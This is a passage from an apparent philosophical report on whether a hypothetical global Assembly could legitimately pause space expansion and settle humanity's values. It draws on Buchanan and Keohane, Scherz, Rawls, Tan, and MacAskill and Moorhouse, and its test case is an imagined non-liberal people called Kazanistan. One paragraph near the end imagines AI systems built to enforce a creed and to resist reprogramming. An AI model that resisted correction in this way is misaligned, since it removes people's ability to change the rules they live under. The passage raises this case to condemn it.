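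Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Explaining Elite Perceptions of Legitimacy in Global Governance*, surveyed 728 people in leading positions about the International Monetary Fund, the UN's climate convention and the Security Council. The survey ran in 2017 and 2018. Respondents came from politics, business, the media, research and civil society in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States, and some worked in international organisations. Those who thought an institution democratic, effective and fair were more likely to have confidence in it.

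These results give modest support to Buchanan and Keohane, who also combine procedure with benefits. If people cared only about benefits, or only about votes, a standard with several parts would describe their values poorly. But the results provide little evidence about non-liberal peoples. Russia was the only clearly undemocratic country in the elite survey, and the views of its leading businesspeople and officials are weak evidence of what devout villagers in Kazanistan think. The surveys also concerned organisations with familiar tasks, and someone who wants the International Monetary Fund to be more democratic may not want any organisation, however democratic, to deliberate about God.

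Surveys can also mislead because people mean different things by "democratic". The World Values Survey, an international poll, asks people what they consider essential to democracy, and the possible answers include both free elections and religious authorities interpreting the laws. Two respondents who both want a "democratic" Assembly may therefore want opposite things. A survey in Kazanistan would do better to describe particular arrangements, such as whether its delegates could appeal a ruling or whether foreign critics could publish there, and ask people why they favoured or opposed each one. Their answers would help to identify the reasons they already held, which the Assembly's founders would need to know before claiming that it was acceptable to them.

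## Power, scope and decisions that cannot be undone

Even if a well-designed survey found that most people in Kazanistan would accept the whole Complex Standard for a trade body, they could still reject it as too weak for the Assembly. Buchanan and Keohane had fairly modest institutions in mind, and it is reasonable to ask more of an institution that proposes to decide what purposes the future should serve.

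### What the standard took for granted

Buchanan and Keohane distinguish global governance institutions from governments in three ways:

1. Their functions are limited.
2. They do not seek a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence within a territory.
3. Their design and major actions require the consent of states.

The Assembly only partly fits this description. The pause is a limited function, but a settlement would govern the use of everything beyond Earth, a wider scope than any government has had. An Assembly able to stop every spacecraft would also have a near-monopoly on force in space.

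Buchanan and Keohane deny that an institution needs every state's consent to be legitimate, but they assume that global institutions depend on states' agreement for their important decisions. Governments could withhold that agreement if the WTO went badly wrong, so judging the WTO by an undemanding standard is not very dangerous. A settlement that applied to states that had refused it, and that no state could later leave, would lack this safeguard.

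Buchanan and Keohane's proviso that the standard holds only "for the time being" does little harm in the case of the WTO. If people agree on a better standard in 2060, they can reform the organisation to meet it. But if the Assembly had already committed the galaxies by then, people could no longer apply the better standard to that decision.

### Why more power needs more justification

Scherz thinks that most accounts of international legitimacy fit only some institutions. In her view, minimal standards such as Buchanan and Keohane's do not address public worries about powerful bodies, and no international body can meet fully democratic standards. She proposes that the requirements for legitimacy should rise with an institution's power to set rules.

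Her reason is that setting rules threatens people's autonomy in two ways. Personal autonomy means being the author of one's own life, and rules can reduce it by removing options. Political autonomy means having equal control, with others, over the rules one lives under. A kindly despot who left people plenty of options might respect their personal autonomy while denying them political autonomy. But people also need institutions to protect their autonomy, so Scherz asks whether an institution's benefits to autonomy justify the risks.

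She measures an institution's power along four dimensions:

1. Scope is the range of issues on which it can make rules. Many small technical powers can add up to a large one, as they did in the European Union.
2. Domain sensitivity is how much those issues matter to people's lives. Rules about marriage are more sensitive than rules about which side of the road to drive on.
3. Applicability is whether its rules reach people directly or only after states have implemented them. Direct rules bypass domestic politics, which is where most people have a say.
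4. Impact is what the rules actually do, including unintended effects and effects on outsiders.

Scherz argues that we should judge an institution by the power it actually has, regardless of the power its documents give it. If a country cannot realistically ignore a recommendation, the recommendation counts as directly applicable.

An institution has a low level of power only if it scores the minimum on all four dimensions. Her example is the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates things like radio frequencies. Any other institution has at least a medium level, and it has a high level if its rules apply directly and it also scores high on another dimension. The European Union has a high level because it makes rules on many subjects and its court held in 1963 that individuals can rely on European law directly.

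| Level of power | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Respect them | Ongoing consent of democratic states | None required |
| Medium | Promote them in the institution's own field | A way for affected people to contest its rules | Rights to be consulted |
| High | Protect them, with enforcement | Representation through democratic states | Rights for both individuals and states to take part |

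Each level also has to meet the requirements of the levels below it, and every institution must have broad transparency and provide comparative benefit. To promote human rights, an institution must find out how its rules might harm them and make a credible effort to prevent that harm. To protect them, it must also act against abuses by others, including those its member states fail to stop.

### The Assembly's rules on this scale

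Scherz does not discuss a body like the Assembly, and she leaves open how to weigh the four dimensions against one another, so the following scores are this report's application of her scheme and are open to argument.

| Rule | Scope | Domain sensitivity | Applicability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Narrow, but wider if it covers AI | Low to medium | Indirect, unless others compel states to comply | High |
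| Access | Narrow | High, since it concerns religion and speech | Indirect, unless residents can invoke it in court | Medium |
| Settlement by shares | Wide | Medium | Direct in effect | Very high |
| Settlement by a single plan | Widest | Highest | Direct in effect | Very high |

The pause has at least a medium level of power because of its impact. If the Assembly's members enforced it by cutting off advanced chips, a small state might have no real choice, and under Scherz's scheme the pause would then count as directly applicable and have to meet the highest standards. Oddly, the Assembly would have to protect human rights inside its member states to be entitled to enforce the pause, which would give it far more power than the pause itself requires. Scherz warns that the scheme is not a strict formula and that an institution's purpose also matters, so the scheme probably needs adjusting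 for bodies with one narrow but very important task.

Access has a high level of power if a resident of Kazanistan can sue the government over a blocked website. A weaker version, in which the Assembly asks governments to report on what their residents can read, would stay at the medium level.

Either form of the settlement must meet the highest standards, and Scherz thinks a voluntary association of democratic states is the best way to meet them. If non-democratic states belong to such a powerful institution, she asks only that it not undermine the conditions of democratic decision-making within them, and she says the question needs further discussion. So her account could explain how a group of democracies might legitimately settle matters among themselves, but not how they could settle them for Kazanistan.

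Her distinction between people subject to an institution and outsiders helps Kazanistan a little more. She argues that if an institution's rules drastically affect outsiders' autonomy, its own members have less reason to comply. A settlement that left Kazanistan nowhere to live by its own values would therefore weaken the Assembly's authority over Norway too.

### Functions and risks

Erman (2018), in *A Function-Sensitive Approach to the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, argues that the right principles of legitimacy vary with what an institution does, such as making law, or making, implementing or monitoring policy. The Assembly does several of these things. When it hosts a worldwide debate, it mainly needs to let everyone speak. When it rules on an asteroid mine, it acts as a judge, and impartiality matters more than representation because having to please voters would make its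 rulings worse. When it settles how states use common resources, it acts as a legislator, and the people bound by the result have a much stronger claim to a say. If the Assembly hosted and judged well for fifty years, it would deserve trust in those roles, but it would not have earned the right to legislate.

*Institutional Facts and Principles of International Political Legitimacy* also argues that the principles should vary with the institution, because people often cannot define a goal properly until they have tried to reach it, especially when causes are hard to trace. Governments can set a tariff, watch what happens and change it. Nobody has tried filling a galaxy with happy digital minds, so the Assembly would be fixing a goal before people had the experience that might teach them what they meant by it.

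According to Scherz, Buchanan's later work explains why criteria of legitimacy vary by weighing the risks and benefits of giving an institution power. This weighing might not be a good way to restrain the Assembly, although it sounds like one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct settlement is worth 1 and a mistaken one 0. If the settlement is reversible, a correct one is worth only 0.9, because people have to hold some resources back, but they have an even chance of noticing a mistaken one and replacing it with a correct one, also worth 0.9.

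| Confidence that the settlement is correct | Expected value if permanent | Expected value if reversible |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.88 |

With these numbers, the permanent settlement looks better to anyone more than about 82 per cent confident in the finding. Decades of deliberation among people who persuade one another may well produce that much confidence, whether or not they are right. Kazanistan's scholars, who think the finding is almost certainly wrong, would reach the opposite conclusion from the same calculation. Weighing risks against benefits therefore cannot settle their disagreement, because the result depends on how much each side trusts the finding.

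### Why the standard cannot authorise a final settlement

The Complex Standard contains a firmer barrier than this. Buchanan and Keohane do not draw attention to it, since they never consider a body that settles values, so the argument is an inference from their standard:

1. A legitimate institution keeps its goals and its terms of accountability open to challenge and revision.
2. A permanent settlement of values closes both. It fixes the goal, and it leaves critics nothing that anyone could still change.
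3. So an institution that makes a permanent settlement stops meeting the standard by making it.
4. So the standard cannot authorise a permanent settlement, even by an institution that has met it in every other respect.

Buchanan and Keohane hold the first premise. They write that the goals of global institutions "may and ought to change over time", and they treat the capacity to revise the terms of accountability as necessary for legitimacy. They allow an exception in extraordinary circumstances, but only for an institution that is able and willing to correct its fault. The exception would not cover a permanent settlement, which would have made correction impossible.

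A better defence of the settlement starts from their reason for wanting openness, which is that people disagree, and are uncertain, about what global institutions should do. Successful reflection might remove the disagreement and uncertainty, and with them the reason for keeping the question open. This has some force in the imaginary case where everyone on Earth agrees, but Kazanistan's refusal means that people still disagree. Even universal agreement might be worth less than it seems. Scherz points out that eighteenth-century democracies in which only men voted were not illegitimate then, although people generally think such a state would be illegitimate now. If one of those democracies could have made its electorate permanent, nearly everyone whose opinion then counted might have approved.

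The argument allows some irreversible acts. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and few people, if any, think it lost its legitimacy by helping to destroy a disease for ever. Afterwards it could still debate its goals and be held accountable for how it pursued them, whereas a final settlement would make the choice of goals itself permanent.

Constitutions are a harder comparison, because some of them put values beyond amendment. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that would affect the principle of human dignity or the democratic character of the state, and most people regard this as legitimate. The ban largely protects the conditions under which Germans can go on arguing about everything else, and it is not strictly permanent, because the final article allows the German people to replace the whole constitution. A treaty clause forbidding anyone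 to settle values permanently would be similar, and it would fit Ord's suggestion that people lock in only a few constraints and keep even those reversible.

Suppose instead that the Assembly's members voted, by the proper procedure, to give up the power to revise its goals. Their right to change those goals comes from the value of keeping them open to revision, and it is hard to see how that value could justify closing them, even though the vote would itself be a revision. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that the principle of freedom does not let people sell themselves into slavery, because the sale gives up the freedom that is the reason for respecting their choices.

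This argument protects even Kazanistan, whose believers deny that ultimate values are open to revision. They can continue to hold their doctrine as certain, because the standard requires openness only of the institution. But they must accept that if the Assembly ever adopted their doctrine, it could not make it permanent for everyone else. A devout government might regret this limit, but Norway would have no reason to accept the standard without it.

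### Waiting, and the right to reopen

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies move permanently out of reach while people deliberate. Languages and religions may die out during a long pause, and people who die before it ends never benefit from what follows. A rule against all irreversible change would forbid waiting as well as acting, so the argument cannot depend on one.

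Whether to wait or settle now can depend on how many options each choice rules out. Waiting a century puts some distant galaxies out of reach but leaves people free to decide what to do with the rest, while a permanent settlement decides everything at once. Waiting will usually keep more options open. But if one state were about to seize most of the accessible resources, dividing them hurriedly might preserve more options than further debate. The standard could allow the Assembly to make that division temporarily, as long as people could still revisit it.

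This reasoning also limits the pause, because a pause that could never end would settle a question of value in favour of those who think nobody should ever make permanent use of space.

Defenders of a settlement could try to answer this argument by including a right to reopen the settlement. If the right worked, the settlement would not be permanent, and the revisability requirement would not exclude it. But whether the right worked would depend on more than the treaty. If the settlement created conscious digital minds, later generations could not simply delete them, since the minds would have interests of their own and perhaps votes. If the Assembly created ten trillion of them and required a majority of all persons to reopen the question, ten billion humans would make up about 0.1 per cent of the electorate and could not reopen it without the minds' support.

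A settlement in stages would be better. If the Assembly committed 1 per cent of the remaining resources each century and reviewed the plan before every step, about 90 per cent would still be uncommitted after a thousand years. Each step would be irreversible, but people could learn from the early ones. Dividing resources among worldviews, as in Ord's conciliation, also leaves more options open than a single plan does. However, a share tied for ever to Kazanistan's present doctrine would bind its believers' descendants as firmly as any plan. To avoid this, the shares would need to belong to peoples who could change their minds.

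### The whaling commission

The requirement that goals stay open does not always help dissenters. In the International Whaling Commission, a majority used that openness to turn the institution against the purpose for which some members had joined.

Fifteen governments signed the whaling convention in 1946. Its stated purpose, in the preamble, was to conserve whale stocks and so make possible "the orderly development of the whaling industry". The Commission it created set catch limits for decades, often far too high, and hunters reduced some species to a tiny fraction of their former numbers. During the 1970s public opinion turned against killing whales at all, and many countries that did not hunt them joined the Commission. In July 1982 it voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The motion required three-quarters of the votes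 cast for and against, or 24 of 32.

The decision was supposed to be provisional, and it committed the Commission to review the zero catch limits by 1990. The Commission's scientists developed a cautious method for calculating safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994 but never used. By then, the main issue for many members was whether people should kill any whales at all, rather than how many they could safely kill. Australia's government, for example, opposes commercial whaling however plentiful the whales are.

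Buchanan and Keohane would probably not object to the change itself, since they expect goals to change and the members followed the treaty's voting procedure. But the members never amended the preamble, so Japan could complain, with some justification, that the Commission's conduct does not match its stated purpose. Defenders of the moratorium could answer that conserving whales was always part of that purpose.

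Dissenting governments could avoid the moratorium in several ways. Under the convention, an amendment does not bind a government that objects in time. Norway objected, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland did not object, but it left in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium. Japan objected, then withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It went on catching whales under a clause that allows hunting for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not meet the terms of that clause.

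In September 2018 the Commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to resume commercial hunting of plentiful species. Japan announced that December that it would leave. It left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, but no longer hunted whales in the Antarctic.

The voting rule explains much of this. Lifting the moratorium takes three-quarters of the votes, as imposing it did. With 68 votes cast, as in 2018, any 18 members can keep a supposedly temporary measure in force indefinitely. This is a further reason for the pause to lapse unless members vote to renew it, since its supporters would then have to win a vote each time they wanted to extend it.

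Neither the pause nor a settlement on a single plan could copy the whaling convention's ways out. Norway's hunting did not stop other countries from protecting whales in their own waters, but a single breach could ruin the pause. A settlement on a single plan would be worse for dissenters, because Japan could still hunt in its own waters after it left the Commission, while Kazanistan would have no equivalent.

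## The case for respecting a people's refusal

A settlement on a single plan would leave Kazanistan nowhere to go, so its government has reason to refuse the Assembly's authority long before anyone reaches one. The argument that this refusal makes no difference runs:

1. An institution that meets the Complex Standard has the right to rule.
2. The Assembly could meet the Complex Standard.
3. A state's refusal does not defeat that right.
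4. So the Assembly may bind Kazanistan.

The first two premises are reasonable for an Assembly that runs the pause, shows outsiders its reasoning and keeps its goals open to revision. The third could mean that the Assembly keeps its right to rule the states that joined, or that it also has a right to rule Kazanistan. The conclusion requires the right to rule Kazanistan, but the case against giving tyrants a veto supports only the right to rule the states that joined. A junta's refusal may deserve no weight, but Rawls explains why a decent people's refusal might deserve some.

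### Decent peoples as equals

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls works out how a reasonably just liberal people should treat societies that are not liberal. He thinks it should not tolerate outlaw states, which wage aggressive wars or violate human rights, but should tolerate decent peoples, who meet two criteria:

1. The society has no aggressive aims. It pursues its ends through diplomacy and trade, and if it seeks wider influence, it respects the independence and liberties of other societies.
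2. Its law secures human rights for all its members and gives them duties that they recognise as moral, rather than as commands backed by force. Its judges and other officials believe, sincerely and not unreasonably, that the law serves a common good.

Rawls's list of human rights includes life, personal property, freedom from slavery, similar treatment of similar cases, and enough liberty of conscience to protect freedom of religion and thought. He allows this liberty to be unequal, so Kazanistan can reserve its highest offices for Muslims. Because of this inequality, a decent people must let its members emigrate and help them do so.

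A decent people must also consult its members seriously. In Kazanistan, everyone belongs to a group represented by a body that includes some of the group's own members. If a group objects to a policy, the government must address the substance of the objection and may not dismiss the objectors as incompetent. Those who find the answer unsatisfactory can explain why, and the government must then give them a fuller one. Rawls imagines that such dissent has already led to important reforms for Kazanistan's women.

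For Rawls, tolerating a people means both leaving it alone and accepting it as an equal member in good standing of a society of peoples. He thinks liberal peoples should tolerate decent ones in this way, and that each side should explain its conduct with reasons the other could share. Many liberals disagree. They say that because non-liberal societies do not treat their members as free and equal, other states are always entitled to put some kind of pressure on them. Rawls replies that this inference begs the question, because nobody can know that these societies are proper targets of pressure before working out which rules peoples should accept.

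Rawls also argues that treating a decent people as inferior may wound its self-respect and that of its members, and cause lasting bitterness. Doing so may stifle reform, because decent societies can change in their own way when their members dissent. He believes that liberal democracy is superior, so he thinks liberals who share this confidence should expect a decent people to see its advantages in time, especially without pressure. He even opposes the United Nations offering its members incentives to become more liberal, and liberal governments paying other peoples to do so, although private citizens may raise money for the purpose.

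Rawls holds that peoples should accept the rules their representatives would choose without knowing how large, rich or strong their own people is. He argues that the representatives of decent and liberal peoples would choose the same rules, including independence, equality, non-intervention and respect for human rights. None would choose to maximise total welfare, because no people would agree in advance that another's gains could outweigh its own losses.

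### What Rawls's view implies for the Assembly's rules

Rawls did not consider a long reflection, but his theory has fairly clear implications for each of the Assembly's rules.

His representatives would probably accept the pause, since none of them would know whether their own people could win a race for the stars. His theory also limits independence. He holds that no people may determine its own future by subjugating another, and he denies that the American South had a right to secede in 1860–61, because it seceded to preserve slavery. This principle does not directly forbid a permanent claim on an empty galaxy, which would subjugate nobody now alive, but his defence of borders does not support the claim either. He thinks a people needs its own territory so that someone takes responsibility for the land that must support it in perpetuity. That gives Kazanistan a reason to look after its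 own land, but not to claim star systems where nobody lives.

The access rule fails as a binding rule. If an organisation of peoples should not even reward members for becoming more liberal, it can hardly require a government to let its residents read criticism of the official faith. The Assembly could still publish its findings, and foreign citizens could urge Kazanistan to allow the findings in. But if the government imprisoned people for reading them, it would probably violate the liberty of conscience that decency requires, and could no longer appeal to the toleration Rawls extends to decent peoples.

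Rawls's representatives would refuse a settlement that filled the galaxy with happy digital minds, since it would require Kazanistan to accept a loss because others would gain more. They could more easily accept dividing the galaxy into shares. Rawls starts from the equality of peoples and allows departures from it that serve ends the peoples share.

If Rawls is right, a decent people that refuses is still bound by the pause, but not by the access rule or a single plan.

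### Objections on behalf of individuals

In *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, Buchanan (2000), who proposed the Complex Standard with Keohane six years later, calls Rawls's theory a set of rules "for a vanished Westphalian world" of separate, largely self-contained sovereign states. He objects that justice ought to govern the global structure of institutions that now exists, and that the populations of states are not "peoples" in Rawls's sense. Rawls therefore has no principles for conflicts between groups inside a state.

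These criticisms barely weaken the case for the pause, because it is a rule between states, and Buchanan finds Rawls's method plausible for rules of that kind. They matter more when Kazanistan refuses to deliberate. Suppose a quarter of its inhabitants belong to a minority faith whose leaders want to join the Assembly's debates. Rawls would have the government consult them and answer their objections, but he gives them no right to take part if the government still refuses.

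In *International Toleration* (2005), the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan argues that Rawls's toleration fails dissenters inside decent societies. A woman in Kazanistan can object to her subordinate position only through her group, whose leaders may be men because of the hierarchy she objects to. Rawls partly anticipates the problem by suggesting that people whose rights a society has violated should hold most of the seats on the body that represents them, but she would still have no vote of her own.

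A citizen whose government denies her equality could leave, but Tan thinks the right to leave is hollow. She would have to leave behind the language, family and friends she grew up with, and no other country has to admit her. She would not count as a refugee under the 1951 convention, because her government does not persecute her.

Tan also rejects the analogy between tolerating a non-liberal religion at home and tolerating a non-liberal government abroad. Liberal states let their citizens hold non-liberal religious beliefs, but they resist citizens who try to replace the liberal constitution. In *Rawls on International Justice*, Pogge (2001) similarly asks why Rawls accommodates non-liberals abroad but not at home.

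In an argument Tan reports, Samuel Freeman replies to Rawls's critics that the imagined representatives of liberal peoples care only about justice in their own societies. They want other societies to be decent, because outlaw states endanger everyone's peace, but do not need them to be liberal. Tan answers that the representatives should speak for individuals, who would want liberal rights wherever they turned out to live. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* defends Rawls on other grounds, arguing that his critics fail to distinguish between using state power to curtail difference and using it to oppress, and that writing liberal egalitarian principles into the rules between peoples would needlessly duplicate entitlements.

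Tan seems right about the woman. Kazanistan treats her unjustly by liberal standards, and passing her complaint through her group's leaders is a poor remedy. But it does not follow that the Assembly has authority over Kazanistan. Tan separates judging that a society is unjust from enforcing that judgment. He doubts that many attempts to impose liberal rights by force would be proportionate, and he prefers criticism, negotiation, educational exchanges, trade incentives and, under some conditions, trade penalties. *Beyond Democracy Promotion* defends Rawls on the ground that non-intervention brings more security than promoting democracy by force. That is plausible, but Tan also opposes force, and the argument does not show that milder pressure is wrong.

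The two philosophers therefore disagree mainly about rewards, penalties and membership. Tan would withhold full membership of the society of peoples from decent societies, partly as an incentive for them to become liberal. Whatever its merits elsewhere, this would be a mistake for the Assembly, because offering seats as a reward for becoming liberal would decide one of the largest questions about value before the Assembly had discussed any of them.

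### Whose refusal it is

When Kazanistan's foreign minister says no, the refusal could belong to the state, to the people or to its members.

Rawls thinks respect is owed to peoples, which, unlike states, have a moral nature, with a proper pride in their history and reasonable interests that they can reconcile with those of others. In *Rawlsian Toleration among Peoples and Its Critics*, Wu defends this view by comparing a people's self-respect with a citizen's. Critics object that equality holds only between individuals, so a society that treats its members unequally cannot demand equal treatment for itself. Rawls answers that a government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on a question of policy, although only the Catholic Church is hierarchical.

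This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not explain why a people's refusal deserves respect. A church matters because of what it means to believers, and Rawls says something similar about peoples when he calls it good for individuals to be attached to their culture and to share in its public life. If that is the reason, a refusal should count for more when more of the people support it, and for less when their government has not asked them.

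On this view a junta's refusal has no weight in itself, but the people under the junta may still be devout, and foreigners should no more force a new creed on them than on Kazanistan's people. Kazanistan's refusal has considerable weight if its government consulted every group and published their objections, but it does not represent the minority that wants to take part. If the Assembly invited individual members of that minority to join its debates, the government might complain that outsiders were dividing its people. But the government asks others to respect its refusal because Kazanistan's people value their own way of life, and the minority's members value theirs too.

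### Refusals that close off other people's futures

What Kazanistan is refusing also matters. It might refuse to deliberate, to change how its own people live, or to accept any limit on acts that close off other people's futures. If Kazanistan stays away from the Assembly, Norwegians lose some good arguments and the chance to persuade its people, but they can still choose any future that was open to them before. If Kazanistan permanently claims a thousand star systems, some of those futures are no longer open to them.

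The distinction is a matter of degree, since nearly everything a state does affects somebody abroad. A workable test is whether the refusal leaves outsiders with roughly the options they had before, or at least lets them recover those options later. This test fits Rawls's requirement that a decent people seek influence only in ways that leave other societies independent.

A government that believes God has commanded it to settle the stars at once will say that the test ignores its duty. But under Rawls's idea of reciprocity, a people that proposes a rule between peoples has to think that others could reasonably accept it. The rule "Any people may take whatever its faith commands" would also let a rival faith take the same stars, which Kazanistan could not reasonably accept.

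The same test limits what the Assembly may do. A single plan for everything beyond Earth would close off Kazanistan's future as permanently as a claim by Kazanistan would close off Norway's. Anyone who relies on this test to hold Kazanistan to the pause must also reject a plan that Kazanistan cannot escape.

### Three refusals by Kazanistan

If Kazanistan bars the Assembly's findings at home, nobody outside loses any options, so the Assembly has no right to make the government lift the ban. The ban does hurt residents who wanted to read the findings, and Tan's complaint about exit suggests a way to help them. States that care about these readers could promise to admit any who leave. The promise would give them somewhere to go if they used the right of emigration that Rawls already requires Kazanistan to honour, and the states that made it would bear the burden themselves.

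The ban would be harder to excuse if Kazanistan were about to accept a permanent share of distant resources, because its residents would be unable to examine an agreement that would bind them and their descendants. The other parties could fairly refuse to sign until the residents had seen it, since a party may set conditions on its own signature.

Suppose instead that Kazanistan launches probes and permanently claims 0.3 per cent of the reachable galaxies. It may sincerely regard this as modest, since an equal share for each of the 193 states in the United Nations would be about 0.52 per cent. But if Kazanistan has ten million of the world's eight billion people, an equal share for each person would give it only 0.125 per cent. Neither rule is obviously right, and Kazanistan has no authority to choose between them for everyone else. The Assembly may therefore hold it to the pause despite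 its refusal. Penalties should aim to undo the claim, by stopping the probes or denying the claim recognition, and should not target the people at home.

The hardest case is a Kazanistan that builds AI systems to bind its descendants to its creed. The systems teach the creed, reject any official who departs from it, and resist reprogramming. The Assembly's pause forbids irreversible steps such as this one, but no foreigner loses anything. Whether the refusal affects others depends on whether the descendants are other people or part of the people that is refusing.

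Every society raises its children in its own ways, as Kazanistan can point out, but children who go through Kazanistan's schools can grow up, object and change the law, and the AI systems would prevent that. Rawls's own reasons for toleration count against Kazanistan here. He asks liberals to respect decent peoples partly because dissent can reform them from within, and he describes Kazanistan's consultation procedure as one that its people have changed from time to time. A government that made further change impossible would remove one of its main grounds for asking others to leave it alone. The same objection would apply if Norway used AI to make its liberal constitution unalterable.

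This is a good reason for others to condemn the project and refuse to supply the chips or models it needs, but a weaker reason for coercion. Rawls holds that other states may not forcibly intervene against a regime that respects human rights, and inspecting Kazanistan's domestic computers would be at least as intrusive as the access rule. In practice, the systems would probably have to punish dissenters or stop people from leaving to work, and other states would then have the ordinary case for intervening to protect basic rights.

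### Designs that would bind Kazanistan less

The Assembly's founders could avoid many of these disputes by claiming less authority. The main options all keep some form of pause.

| Design | What Kazanistan must still accept | What the others give up |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only | No irreversible steps | A common inquiry and an agreed way to end the pause |
| Opt-outs | The pause and a limit on its own share | A plan that covers everything |
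| A deliberation for each tradition | The pause | Regular criticism from outside the tradition |
| Advisory findings | The pause | A way to put the findings into effect |

A pause alone would be the easiest option to defend to Kazanistan, but states might tolerate an open-ended ban for fifty years and then start to cheat.

Under a system of opt-outs, Kazanistan could leave the settlement and take a share in proportion to its population. If states with 30 per cent of the world's people did the same, the joint plan would still cover the other 70 per cent. But a government would also opt out on behalf of its dissenters. The founders could reduce this problem by attaching shares to individuals. An emigrant would then take one ten-millionth of Kazanistan's share with her, which would give other countries a reason to admit her and her own government a reason to treat her well.

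Separate deliberations would let Muslims, Buddhists and secular liberals each work from their own premises. But a doubter in Kazanistan might be placed with the scholars she disagreed with, so it would be better to let individuals choose which deliberation to join.

Advisory findings fit Rawls's view most easily, because he lets peoples criticise one another freely. But by Scherz's test of actual power, such findings would become binding if banks and chip suppliers dealt only with states that followed them.

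Opt-outs and shares depend on compromise between value systems. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that people will all come to hold the right values and act on them. They are more hopeful about bargaining, since groups that want different things can trade and each get much of what they want.

An example with invented numbers shows the possible gain. A religious bloc values all the nearby star systems together at 0.9 and all the distant galaxies at 0.1, because believers want to live within reach of Mecca. A secular bloc wants as many happy minds as possible, wherever they are, so it values the nearby systems at 0.1 and the far more numerous distant ones at 0.9. If each bloc takes half of both, each gets 0.5. If the religious bloc takes everything nearby and the secular bloc takes the rest, each gets 0.9.

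MacAskill and Moorhouse regard threats as a serious danger to this kind of bargain. Suppose the secular bloc threatened to fill its galaxies with something the believers considered blasphemous, which would reduce the value of the believers' result from 0.9 to 0.3. The believers would do better to give up as much as two-thirds of their nearby systems, worth 0.6, than to let that happen. A people that cares more about what others do is easier to extort. Even the most permissive design therefore needs a rule against such threats, and that rule would have to bind states that refused to join.

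Some convictions also cannot be accommodated by a trade. If Kazanistan's scholars believe that nobody anywhere should create digital minds, no share of the galaxies will satisfy them. The test of whether an act closes off others' futures would not support their objection unless the minds suffered, and in that case the minds themselves would have a claim to protection.

It is also unclear how freely peoples should be able to trade their shares. MacAskill has warned that without an agreed process, the result may be "seizers keepers", in which whoever reaches the resources first holds them indefinitely. According to Goldstein and Salib, MacAskill and Moorhouse have also raised, without endorsing it, the idea of dividing space equally among all persons and allowing only limited trade. Limits on trade would stop one generation in Kazanistan from selling what its grandchildren might want, but they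 would also rule out some bargains like the one between the two blocs. Goldstein and Salib oppose very small holdings because such holdings make deals costly and let a few owners hold out.

Their own picture of the far future suggests how to combine these designs. They imagine a hierarchy of federated levels in which levels covering more territory impose weaker requirements, while some planets govern themselves with little outside input. On this model, the pause and the rule against threats would bind every state, and only volunteers would accept the access rule or a joint plan. Kazanistan could stay at the outermost level permanently. Its main worry would be trade. If the richest states all joined the inner levels and traded mostly with one another, staying out could become as costly as staying out of the WTO.
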